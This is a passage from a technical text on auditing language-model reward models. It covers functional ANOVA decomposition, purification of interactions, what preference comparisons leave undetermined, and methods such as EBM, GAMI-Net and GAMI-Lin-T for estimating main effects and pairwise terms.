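Correlation can also create main effects where a formula seems to have none. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, works out the pure terms for the product of two Gaussian features. If the score is $r = tl$ and the correlation between thoroughness and length is 0.5, then

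$$f_t = 0.4\,(t^2 - 1), \qquad f_l = 0.4\,(l^2 - 1), \qquad f_{tl} = tl - 0.4\,(t^2 + l^2) + 0.3$$

An auditor would see two U-shaped curves, as if the reward model gave high scores to both very short and very long answers. The curves are correct as averages, because long answers tend to be thorough and short ones superficial, and the product is positive in both cases. The interaction accounts for all the variance of this score when the features are independent, 36% when their correlation is 0.5, and about 1% when it is 0.9.

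If the data contained no short bulleted answers, purification would leave an interaction of zero in the other three cells and put −2 in the empty one. That value would come from the surrogate's extrapolation, so heatmaps should leave cells without data blank.

### Prisons, houses and hospitals

Lengerich and colleagues tried purification on two kinds of model. The first, XGB2, uses gradient boosting with trees of depth two, added one at a time so that each corrects the errors that remain. Its training doesn't favor main effects, so much of what they could express ends up in interactions. The second is a GA2M that fits its main effects before its interactions. The researchers also compared three sets of weights. Uniform weights count every cell equally, empirical weights use each cell's share of the training data, and "Laplace" weights add the two so that empty cells still count a little.

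Their first test was COMPAS, the criminal-justice risk score that Tan and colleagues had already imitated with transparent models. After purification, the main effects of XGB2 were much closer to those of the GA2M and of an additive model without interactions. Boosting with only one split per tree gave many effects the opposite sign. It has no interactions to purify, so the disagreement must come from how it was fitted. The choice of weights considerably changed the strength of the main effects. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also changed their direction. One passage says the weights occasionally reversed a sign, and another says they changed only the strength.

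When XGB2 was fitted to California house prices, its unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artifact, which the researchers traced to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Bénard compared purified terms with TreeSHAP, a tool for explaining tree ensembles, also on California housing data. The variance of the interaction between latitude and longitude was 16% of the model's output variance with TreeSHAP and 4% with purification. The purified main effects also showed more clearly that prices are lower in the north and east.

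The third data set, MIMIC-III, covers patients in intensive care, and the models predicted whether they would die in hospital. For age, purification made no visible difference to the GA2M but a noticeable one to XGB2. The main effect of blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measurement that took part in many interactions, changed significantly even in the GA2M, so fitting main effects first is not enough to make them pure. The shape of the blood urea nitrogen curve near a level of 50 also depended on the weights.

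Lengerich and colleagues argue that the correct weights are those of the true data distribution, which is seldom known. For a reward model, it isn't obvious which distribution that would be. Length and bullets can be combined differently in the reward model's training data, in responses from the language model before training, and in responses from the policy afterwards. An auditor has to pick one of these distributions and name it in the report. Uniform weights avoid the choice but count unrealistic responses as heavily as ordinary ones.

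### Purification by regression

Another way to purify an interaction is to regress it on its own two features. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, do this in a method they first called GAMI-Tree and later GAMI-Lin-T. It builds a pairwise model from trees that have a straight line or a spline (a flexible curve) in each leaf. After fitting, it evaluates the interaction $g_{jk}$ on every training example and fits an additive model $h_j(z_j) + h_k(z_k)$ to those values. It then makes the exchange

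$$\tilde g_{jk} = g_{jk} - h_j - h_k, \qquad \tilde g_j = g_j + h_j, \qquad \tilde g_k = g_k + h_k$$

The new interaction is the residual of a least-squares regression, so it is uncorrelated with the regression's predictors and therefore with every function of one feature that the splines can represent. The regression estimates all the row and column means together, whereas mass-moving alternates between them. In the reward table with correlated weights, regressing the starting interaction gives $-0.2 + L + B$, and subtracting this leaves +0.2 and −0.8 in a single step.

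The method also works without bins and takes its weights from the sample, so kinds of answers that appear more often count more. But if the splines are too stiff to follow a sharp bend in $h_j$, some of the main effect stays in the interaction.

*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (Hu, Nair and colleagues, 2023) compared GAMI-Lin-T with two other methods on a million home loans. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GA2M that did not purify its terms at the time, and GAMI-Net uses neural networks and only penalises overlap between the terms. All three predicted almost equally well, with ROC-AUCs between 0.850 and 0.856. But the prediction horizon ranked seventh in importance among the main effects in GAMI-Lin-T, tenth in GAMI-Net and outside the top ten in the EBM. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to how each method separates main effects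 from interactions. The methods also fit and select terms differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of purification.

Bénard objects that mass-moving needs the distribution of the inputs, but analysts usually have only a sample. This objection is weaker for a pairwise term, because the method then needs only the joint frequencies of two features, which an auditor can count. It is stronger for larger groups of features or fine bins, where most cells are nearly empty. His alternative, TreeHFD, handles each tree separately and finds all its terms by solving one least-squares problem, which penalises both errors in reproducing the tree and slices whose mean isn't zero.

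On nine public data sets, TreeHFD with main effects and pairs missed at most 3% of the variance of the original tree ensemble. The correlation between an interaction and either of its main effects was at most 0.07 on the seven data sets with a reported figure, while for TreeSHAP it reached 0.85. The computation TreeHFD needs grows steeply with the depth of the trees. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) applies the same decomposition to inputs that measure how closely an image matches named concepts. These are more similar to a judge's ratings of a text than inputs such as age or latitude are.

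### Uniqueness and its limits

For a given function and reference distribution with no empty combinations, purification leaves only one possible set of terms. It doesn't change any predictions, so a surrogate with a fidelity of 0.4 to the reward model still has a fidelity of 0.4 afterwards. Two surrogates that fit equally well can still have different pure terms because they are different functions.

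Main effects can look worse after purification. In the intensive-care models, some curves became more jagged because roughness hidden in the interactions moved into them. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models estimate interactions with a lot of noise. In preliminary work, they found that simplifying the purified curves sometimes made predictions slightly more accurate. But simplifying the curves changes the model, so an auditor who does it should measure fidelity again.

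Purification also does not recover the formula behind a score. Hu and colleagues give the example of $|x_1| \cdot x_2$. If the features are independent standard Gaussians, the pure terms are a main effect of about $0.8\,x_2$ and an interaction of $(|x_1| - 0.8)\,x_2$. These terms sum exactly to the original product, but few readers would recognise it from a straight line and a heatmap.

Bénard proves a result he calls causal variable selection. If a tree ignores a feature, the decomposition gives that feature no terms, even when it is correlated with features the tree uses. But the guarantee covers only the tree ensemble. A surrogate that uses length and bullets as stand-ins for an unmeasured feature can still show a pure interaction that the reward model doesn't have.

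## What do preference comparisons leave undetermined?

Purification gives a unique set of terms for a given reward model. But many reward models fit the same preference comparisons equally well, and some of their terms differ. The comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. They provide some information about the scale of the scores, but how much this matters depends on how developers use the scores.

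Let $C(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and suppose a second reward model adds it to every score of the first. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$[r(x,y_1) + C(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + C(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. If two reward models differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they predict every human choice with the same probability, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call such rewards equivalent in *Direct Preference Optimization* and prove that they have the same optimal policy when training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling also picks the same response under both.

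The shift $C(x)$ causes problems in practice when developers combine reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own $C(x)$. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have this ambiguity.

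### Which terms the comparisons fix

Prompt features $p$, such as the topic or the length of the question, are the same for every response to a prompt. Response features $q$ can differ between those responses. Similarity to the prompt is a response feature in this sense, although measuring it requires both texts. Any score that depends on these features can be written as

$$r = \mu + a(p) + b(q) + c(p,q)$$

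where $a$ contains the main effects of prompt features and the interactions among them, $b$ does the same for response features, and $c$ contains every interaction between the two groups. The difference between two responses to one prompt is

$$r_1 - r_2 = b(q_1) - b(q_2) + c(p,q_1) - c(p,q_2)$$

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant and the prompt term $a$, so comparisons determine $b + c$ only up to an unknown function of the prompt. Hooker's conditions assign that function to $a$ and divide the rest between the response term $b$ and the interaction term $c$ in only one way, as long as the reference distribution is fixed and has no empty combinations. Comparisons can therefore determine response effects and prompt-by-response interactions, but they leave terms made only of prompt features arbitrary.

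In this invented example, model B adds 4 points to every answer to a how-to question and otherwise agrees with model A:

| | Plain | Bulleted | Gain from bullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, how-to question | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model A, personal question | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Model B, how-to question | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Model B, personal question | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If all four kinds of answer are equally common, the pure terms are:

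| | Type of question | Bullets | Interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ±0.5 | ±0.5 | ±1 | 67% |
| Model B | ±2.5 | ±0.5 | ±1 | 13% |

The two models rank every pair of answers to the same question identically, yet the interaction looks dominant in one and minor in the other. Purification can't fix this because it preserves every score, including the extra 4 points. An auditor has to remove the prompt-only part before computing any shares.

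Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, argue for a similar step in reinforcement learning generally, replacing a reward with a simpler equivalent one and then interpreting that. In small grid worlds, they disguised simple rewards with changes that don't affect the best policy, and their method recovered something close to the originals. Rewards learned from comparisons stayed noisy after preprocessing, so the method doesn't remove everything that makes a learned reward hard to read.

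### Fitting the surrogate to differences

The prompt-only part also affects fidelity. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measure how much of the variance in a set of scores lies between prompts. For the human ratings in the HelpSteer2 data set this share is close to zero, but a reward model's $C(x)$ can make it much larger. If $s$ is the share for the reward model's scores, the ordinary fidelity of a surrogate on pooled scores is

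$$R^2 = s\,R^2_{\text{between}} + (1-s)\,R^2_{\text{within}}$$

where the first $R^2$ on the right measures how well the surrogate predicts each prompt's average score and the second how well it predicts deviations from that average. At $s = 0.5$, a surrogate that predicts the averages perfectly and nothing else has a fidelity of 0.5, although it can't predict a single comparison. One that ignores the averages but reproduces 80% of the variance within prompts has only 0.4.

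Pooling can also distort the effects themselves. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 2 and 3, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words with scores of 0 and 1. For each question, another 100 words adds a point, but a straight line fitted to all four answers falls by 0.6 points per 100 words. Adding 8 points to both answers to the hard question would change that slope to +2.6 without affecting any comparison between answers to the same question. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that a pooled linear fit always mixes the within-prompt and between-prompt relationships, and suggests that length is especially vulnerable because harder prompts tend to get longer answers.

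The remedy is to fit the surrogate to differences between responses to the same prompt. With response features $q_k$ and prompt features $p_m$, the pairwise form becomes

$$\hat r_i = \sum_k f_k(q_{ik}) + \sum_{k<l} f_{kl}(q_{ik}, q_{il}) + \sum_{m,k} g_{mk}(p_m, q_{ik})$$

and the fitting problem is

$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \sum_x \frac{1}{n_x^2} \sum_{i<j} \big[(r_i - r_j) - (\hat r_i - \hat r_j)\big]^2$$

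where $i$ and $j$ are responses to prompt $x$ and $n_x$ is the number of responses to it. The surrogate has no constant and no terms made only of prompt features, since these would cancel. Dividing by $n_x^2$ keeps prompts with many responses, and therefore many pairs, from dominating the fit. Prompts with a single response contribute nothing.

This is close to an old method for modeling human choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that a Bradley–Terry model with linear effects is a logistic regression on feature differences, an approach that dates from 1973. A surrogate can use least squares instead because the auditor sees the reward model's scores, not only which response won.

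The auditor can avoid listing pairs because the inner sum, divided by $n_x^2$, equals the average squared deviation of the errors from their mean for that prompt. The auditor can therefore subtract each prompt's average from the scores and from every term of the surrogate, then run an ordinary regression. If only the scores are centred, the slope can be wrong. In the example with the easy and hard questions, regressing centred scores on raw length gives a slope of 0.2 instead of 1. For curved effects, the auditor must compute the curve's values before subtracting their average, because centring length first would turn "long" into "longer than the other answers".

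After fitting, the auditor purifies the terms and discards whatever moves into main effects of prompt features. Fidelity should use the same differences, on prompts the surrogate has not seen:

$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \sum_i (e_i - \bar e_x)^2}{\sum_x \sum_i (r_i - \bar r_x)^2}, \qquad e_i = r_i - \hat r_i$$

where $\bar e_x$ and $\bar r_x$ are the averages for prompt $x$. Variance shares for single terms need the same centring, since even a pure response effect can vary between prompts if some prompts attract longer answers.

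### When prompt averages matter

Some uses do compare scores across prompts. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool of responses as training data will take more from prompts with high average scores. To test whether these averages carry useful information, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score on separately generated responses, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences, so its prompt averages contained some information about quality even though its training loss did not depend on them.

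They also trained small reward models with and without each prompt's average human rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without this target was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), but the model trained with it selected responses rated 0.12 points higher. An audit of a reward model that filters data across prompts should therefore keep $a(p)$ and report it separately.

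Training data that compares responses to different prompts could determine these terms. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores are comparable only between items, or kinds of items, that training comparisons connect. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Enough comparisons across prompts would leave only a single constant undetermined, instead of a function of the prompt.

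### The scale when scores train a policy

If judges always chose the better response, comparisons would reveal only the order of the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model they also reveal distances, because each win rate corresponds to one gap between scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons of this kind are more informative than noiseless ones, but stress that the result depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For example, the gap for a 95% win rate is 3 times the gap for 73% under the Bradley–Terry model, but would be about 2.7 times if judges' errors followed a Gaussian curve. In practice, as Sun and colleagues observe, developers usually compare each response only once, so the reward model has to estimate win rates from similar examples.

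Distances matter in training. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for leaving it. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. It also doubles every term in the decomposition but leaves variance shares and fidelity unchanged, so an auditor can't tell from those two measures how strongly a term will act in training. Dividing the terms by $\beta$ gives that information. In the earlier reward table for length and bullets, adding bullets raises the score of a short answer by 1 point and a long one by 3. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy therefore multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer over an otherwise similar plain one by 2.7 for short answers and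 by 20 for long ones. The double difference of 2 is the logarithm of the ratio between these factors.

Some PPO implementations divide each batch of rewards by its standard deviation. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that this multiplies the effective penalty by that standard deviation, which changes as the policy changes. Auditors would need to know the standard deviation to convert their ANOVA terms into changes in odds.

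A nonlinear transformation of the score can change the interactions. Suppose a score is the product of an accuracy rating and a clarity rating, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The interaction accounts for one seventh of the variance. The logarithm of the score puts all responses in the same order, but it has no interaction because it is the sum of the logarithms of the ratings. Lengerich and colleagues tested their purification algorithm on mixtures of the product and its logarithm. The interaction disappeared for the pure logarithm and grew steadily as the share of the product increased.

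Developers do bend the scale. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose training on

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The formula flattens gains above the reference. If one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw score at $\beta = 1$ raises the odds of the better one by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed score. Subtracting the reference also removes $C(x)$, which any curved transformation would otherwise turn into differences between responses.

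For the table of length and bullets, the double difference depends on the reference:

| Score used in training | Double difference |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 |
| Transformed, reference scores 4 | 1.39 |
| Transformed, reference scores 1 | 0.02 |
| Transformed, reference scores 0 | −0.08 |

An interaction in the raw score may have almost no effect on the policy, and transforming the score can create an interaction that the raw score lacked. An audit of a score used to train a policy should therefore decompose the score that the training algorithm receives, after any transformation.

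### The scale when scores only rank

Best-of-N sampling selects the same response under any increasing transformation of the reward, even if the transformation differs between prompts. The size of an interaction therefore has no fixed meaning. For example, if the four rewards for length and bullets are 0, 1, 1 and 4, their square roots are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which have no interaction.

Statisticians call such an interaction removable. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 simulated observations, where the interaction is significant in a regression on the outcome but not in one on its logarithm. The review *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) warns against choosing a scale that is hard to understand merely to remove an interaction. It also points out that an interaction that reverses an effect is never removable. In both model A and model B, bullets raise the score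 of answers to how-to questions and lower it for answers to personal ones, and no increasing transformation can give those two effects the same sign.

An interaction without a reversal can still affect rankings once there is a third feature. Suppose accuracy adds 2 points to every score in the table of length and bullets. Among short answers, an accurate plain answer then beats an inaccurate bulleted one by 2 to 1. Among long answers, the inaccurate bulleted one wins by 4 to 3. No sum of separate effects for length, bullets and accuracy can produce both results on any scale. For a reward model that only ranks answers, auditors should report changes of order like this one and measure how often the surrogate ranks the same answer higher as the reward model does. They can still fit the surrogate to raw scores, but shouldn't interpret an interaction's share of the variance as its importance.

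## How are main effects and pairwise terms estimated?

An auditor estimates the curves and tables of the pairwise form from a set of scored responses and their measured features. The main obstacle is the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 features and 1,225 for 50. With five bins per feature, each pair needs 16 numbers beyond its two main effects, so a full set of interactions takes 3,040 numbers for 20 features and 19,600 for 50. The common algorithms therefore fit main effects first, use a quick filter to choose a few pairs, and fit only those. This works well when features are independent, but text features are usually correlated, in which case the filter can miss real interactions and main effects can absorb them.

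### Explainable boosting machines

Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced the GA2M in 2013, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) in the InterpretML package is an implementation of their method. Ideally, they would have found the pair that most improved the model, added it, refitted everything, and repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. That was too slow for large data sets, so they divided the work into stages:

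1. Sort the values of each feature into as many as 256 bins with equal numbers of examples.
2. Fit the main effects by boosting, with small trees that each split on a single feature.
3. Fix the main effects and compute the residuals, which are the parts of the scores they don't explain.
4. Rank all pairs on the residuals with a filter called FAST and keep the best ones.
5. Fit the selected pairs to the residuals, again by boosting.

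For each pair of features, FAST cuts each feature's range once, which divides responses into four quadrants, such as short plain, short bulleted, long plain and long bulleted. It predicts the average residual in each quadrant and measures the squared error that remains. It tries every combination of cuts and ranks the pair by the lowest error. It computes these errors from running totals, so each pair needs only one pass through the examples.

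In the reward table for length and bullets, the quadrants match the four kinds of answer, so the filter's gain equals the variance of the pure interaction. That variance falls from 0.25 with equal weights to 0.05 at a correlation of 0.9. The pair therefore drops in the ranking as the correlation rises, even though its double difference stays the same.

For step 5, Lou and colleagues used trees that choose three cuts together, one on the first feature and a separate cut on the second feature on each side of that cut. Ordinary decision trees wouldn't work because they begin with the best split on one feature. Once the main effects are in place, no single split reduces the error, so the first choice would be arbitrary.

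Lou and colleagues compared the GA2M with a main-effects model and random forests on ten data sets. With the main-effects model's error set to 1, the GA2M's error averaged 0.84 on the five regression tasks and that of random forests averaged 0.83. On the five classification tasks, the figures were 0.81 and 0.79. In letter recognition, pairwise terms cut the error rate from 17.8% to 8.6%, compared with 6.2% for a random forest. The task closest to scoring text was predicting the relevance of search results from 136 features. Pairwise terms reduced the error there only from 0.75 to 0.73, and 1,000 random pairs did as well as the 1,000 that FAST chose.

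Identifying the right pairs is harder than predicting well. In a test with 10,000 examples and 11 interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of them at the top of its list but placed the weakest below a false pair. It took about ten seconds in all. Grove, a more accurate method, found all 11 but took almost a week. With 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs, FAST needed at least a million examples to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 would mean that every true pair ranked above every false one. An auditor with a few thousand scored responses should therefore start with a short list of features.

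### GAMI-Net

*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) replaces the EBM's trees with small neural networks, one for each main effect and one for each selected pair. Its curves are continuous, whereas an EBM's have steps. Three constraints are meant to keep the result readable.

- Sparsity: the algorithm adds terms in order of importance and stops when the error on held-out data is within 1% of its minimum.
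- Heredity: a pair is eligible only if at least one of its features has a main effect in the model. This is the weak version of the rule, and the strong version requires both.
- Marginal clarity: training penalises overlap between an interaction and its features' main effects.

The algorithm first fits and prunes the main effects. It then uses FAST to choose up to 20 eligible pairs, fits their interactions to the residuals, and prunes them. Finally, it trains all the remaining terms together, so the main effects can still change after the interactions are added.

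The clarity penalty for a main effect $h_j$ and an interaction $f_{jk}$ is

$$\Omega(h_j, f_{jk}) = \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_i h_j(x_{ij})\, f_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) \right|$$

GAMI-Net's penalty is weaker than Hooker's condition because it discourages overlap only with the fitted main effect, while Hooker's condition rules out overlap with every function of a single feature. If the main effect is a straight line and the feature's distribution is symmetric, the interaction can contain a U-shaped effect of the same feature without being penalised. If pruning has removed the main effect, there is no penalty for overlap with that feature. An auditor who uses GAMI-Net should still purify the terms afterwards.

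Yang and colleagues tested GAMI-Net on an artificial formula with 100 features. Only six of them affected the output, through two main effects and two interactions. After purification, the formula has six main effects and two interactions. With 10,000 examples and uniformly distributed features, GAMI-Net found exactly those eight terms. An EBM kept all 100 main effects and 20 pairs, and the true terms accounted for only about 80% of the total importance.

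### GAMI-Lin-T

Hu and colleagues went back to boosted trees. A tree for a main effect splits on one feature and fits a line to that feature in each leaf. A tree for an interaction splits on one feature and fits a spline of the other, so the curve for length can differ between plain and bulleted answers. At each step the algorithm improves only the most useful term, whereas an EBM cycles through all the terms and gives some weight even to irrelevant features.

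For each pair, the filter fits two trees of the same kind to the residuals, swapping the roles of the features, and keeps the better result. These trees can capture patterns that a split into four quadrants misses. For 50 features, filtering took about two seconds with 100,000 examples and about a minute with ten million.

The biggest change is that after fitting main effects, filtering pairs and fitting the interactions, the algorithm repeats these steps on the remaining errors. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if neither the main-effect stage nor the interaction stage improves the model, and then purifies the terms.

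### The Wells Fargo comparison

Hu and colleagues compared the three methods with XGBoost, a boosting method that can use interactions of any order. They simulated data from four formulas, each with 30 features. Ten features determined the outcome, ten had no influence but could be correlated with those ten, and ten were independent of both groups. The noise had a variance of 0.25, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of 0.25. The averages over ten random splits of 500,000 examples were:

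| Interactions in the formula | Correlation | XGBoost | EBM | GAMI-Net | GAMI-Lin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 simple products | 0 | 0.349 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.261 |
| 45 simple products | 0.5 | 0.454 | 0.690 | 0.266 | 0.270 |
| Eight different shapes | 0 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| Eight different shapes | 0.5 | 0.344 | 0.355 | 0.311 | 0.260 |
| Four, two with sine waves | 0 | 0.311 | 0.263 | 0.256 | 0.260 |
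| Four, two with sine waves | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.461 | 0.445 | 0.271 |
| Pairs and two three-way terms | 0 | 0.337 | 0.570 | 0.553 | 0.559 |
| Pairs and two three-way terms | 0.5 | 0.386 | 0.764 | 0.335 | 0.337 |

With uncorrelated features, the three pairwise methods performed almost equally well. At a correlation of 0.5, the EBM did much worse because of problems with its main effects, although with the first formula it still ranked all 45 true pairs above the false ones.

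A small example shows what happens. Suppose the score is $r = tl$, the product of thoroughness and length, and a third feature, politeness $u$, has no effect on it. All three are standard Gaussian features, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The best fit with main effects alone is

$$0.5 + 0.39\,(t^2-1) + 0.39\,(l^2-1) + 0.06\,(u^2-1)$$

Politeness gets a U-shaped curve because very polite answers tend to be long and thorough, and very impolite ones short and superficial, so the square of politeness helps to predict the product of thoroughness and length. An EBM fits and freezes this curve before it fits any pairwise term. The interaction between thoroughness and length doesn't depend on politeness, so it can't remove the curve later. The first simulated formula has 45 such products, and the same calculation gives each of the ten correlated but irrelevant features a curve of about $0.13\,(x^2-1)$.

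Refitting the main effects solves the problem. In their 2022 paper on the same algorithm, Hu and colleagues compared its error after one round with its error after repeated rounds. With correlated features, repetition reduced the error from 0.563 to 0.269 for the first formula and from 0.700 to 0.337 for the formula with three-way terms. With uncorrelated features, it changed the error by at most 0.006. The first round also produced a false curve for an irrelevant feature, which the second round cancelled by adding its mirror image. GAMI-Net gets a similar benefit from its last stage.

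When the true function had three-way terms and the features were independent, all the pairwise methods were much less accurate than XGBoost. At a correlation of 0.5, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Lin-T were more accurate than XGBoost, because lower-order terms could then approximate part of the three-way ones. A good pairwise fit on correlated features therefore doesn't prove that the underlying function has only pairwise interactions.

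On the mortgage data, which had more than 50 predictors, XGBoost's ROC-AUC of 0.861 was only slightly above those of the three pairwise models, but the three differed in which interactions they identified as important. GAMI-Lin-T's top four included credit score's interactions with the unemployment rate and with an indicator for dates before the 2007 financial crisis. The EBM found neither, but selected several pairs involving late delinquency, which applied to 0.2% of the loans. GAMI-Net's filter selected many of the same pairs, but the model kept only six interactions after pruning, none of them between credit score and unemployment. When the researchers let more pairs through the filter, GAMI-Net found that interaction and predicted better.

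The disagreement shows that methods with similar accuracy can find different interactions. It can't show which method is right, because nobody knows the correct interactions for these loans. The comparison also comes from the developers of GAMI-Lin-T, two of whom helped develop GAMI-Net. Its strongest evidence is about repeated fitting, because it ran the same algorithm with and without repetition.

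### What a filter can miss

Heredity rules can exclude an interaction before any filter is applied to it. The reward model in the earlier example gives 0.25 to responses with either a list or a summary and −0.25 to those with both or neither. If the four combinations are equally common, neither feature has a main effect. GAMI-Net would prune both curves and never consider the pair, although their interaction accounts for the entire score. An EBM tests every pair, and FAST would find this one easily because the four quadrants match the pattern exactly.

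The outcome also depends on which responses the auditor collects, even when the reward model stays the same. If lists and summaries are independent and only 10% of responses have a summary, adding a list raises the average score by 0.4. The list then has a main effect, and the pair passes the weak heredity rule.

Heredity is especially unsuitable when a surrogate fits differences between responses to the same prompt, because prompt features then have no main effects. A strong heredity rule would exclude every interaction between a prompt feature and a response feature, and a weak rule would exclude those whose response feature has no main effect. If bullets add two points to answers to how-to questions and subtract two from answers to personal questions, and both kinds of question are equally common, bullets have no main effect and the weak rule drops their interaction with question type.

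Yang and colleagues defend heredity as a way to shorten the search and make models easier to understand. They also cite a meta-analysis of published factorial experiments, which suggests that heredity usually holds in practice. Removing the rule made no significant difference to accuracy in their simulation and none at all on bank marketing data. But both interactions in the simulated formula come with main effects, so the simulation didn't test the case where the rule fails. An auditor with 190 pairs can test them all and should switch the rule off.

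Correlation creates a different problem for filters that look at one pair at a time. If length and politeness are correlated and length interacts with bullets, politeness will seem to interact with bullets too. In the second Wells Fargo formula, spurious interactions like this, caused by the six strong ones, pushed two weaker but real interactions out of the top ten for both the EBM and GAMI-Net, even with ten times as much data. GAMI-Lin-T missed the same two in its first round but found them in its second, after the strong interactions had accounted for most of the spurious ones' apparent effect.

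Lou and colleagues had expected false pairs of this kind but considered them fairly harmless, because later fitting can reduce their weight. In one of their tests, where two features had a correlation of 0.95, FAST selected a false pair and its weight fell quickly during boosting. But fitting can't restore a real pair that the filter left out unless the algorithm filters again.

The shape of an interaction also matters, because four quadrants are a poor approximation to a wave that rises and falls several times. With correlated features, the EBM and GAMI-Net both missed the two sine-wave interactions in the third formula, and their errors in the table are correspondingly high. Rewards probably don't follow sine waves, but a bonus for lists could peak at medium length and disappear for very short and very long answers, and one cut in length would capture only part of that pattern.

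### Networks with unique terms built in

Newer work changes how the terms are represented. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, build each main effect from smooth steps:

$$\phi(x) = 1 - s(x) + c\, s(x), \qquad s(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{x-b}{\gamma}\right), \qquad c = -\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[s]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}$$

The step moves from 1 to $c$ around the point $b$, and $\gamma$ controls how gradual the change is. The choice of $c$ makes the step's average zero. A main effect is a weighted sum of such steps. An interaction is a weighted sum of products of two steps, one per feature, so it averages to zero over either feature while the other stays fixed. This holds for any parameter values, so the network satisfies the condition throughout training, whereas GAMI-Net only penalises overlap and GAMI-Lin-T removes it at the end.

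Park and colleagues fitted the network to ten random training samples from each of nine data sets and measured how much its terms varied. The pairwise version's instability scores ranged from 0.026 to 0.053, and were lower on every data set than those of two neural networks without the condition, which ranged from 0.038 to 0.089. In three simulations, the new network also distinguished real terms from absent ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.94, while the other two scored between 0.31 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The pairwise version tied with XGBoost for the best average rank in predictive accuracy among ten models.

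The terms are unique only for a reference distribution in which the features are independent, because the condition averages over each feature separately. In the reward table, this network's interaction would be +0.5 and −0.5 even when the features have a correlation of 0.6, where Hooker's condition gives +0.2 and −0.8. An auditor who wants terms for the responses that actually occur would still have to purify the network's terms with the joint weights.

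This approach, too, needs a filter to choose pairs. On three data sets with 136 to 699 features, Park and colleagues chose the pairs with a separate method before fitting. On one of these data sets, which involved scoring search results, main effects alone gave an error of 0.756, and adding the selected pairs reduced it only to 0.754.

Neural networks like these have a practical advantage for reward models because an auditor can train them on differences between responses to the same prompt by changing only the loss. A tree-based method also needs a new way to choose its splits, because under that loss the best prediction for one response depends on the predictions for the others.

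### Reading terms off a fixed model

Auditors can also estimate the terms without boosting or training a new network. The simplest way is to bin two features, average the reward model's scores in each cell of the grid, and subtract the row and column effects. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead bins every feature, fits all main effects and pairs to the network's outputs in one least-squares regression, and centres the resulting tables so that each row and column sums to zero. This is in effect a coarse GA2M without a filter. The centring gives every cell equal weight, however rare it is.

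Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods based on Shapley values. They used an artificial design with five yes/no features and two regression tasks, one with five inputs and one with about eight. They scored each method by how well it ranked the five strongest interactions, with 1 for a perfect ranking. ORACLE scored highest on all three data sets and reached 1 on the artificial one, where ORACLE's regression has the same form as the true formula. Some Shapley methods matched or slightly beat ORACLE on a measure of how useful the selected pairs would be for interventions.

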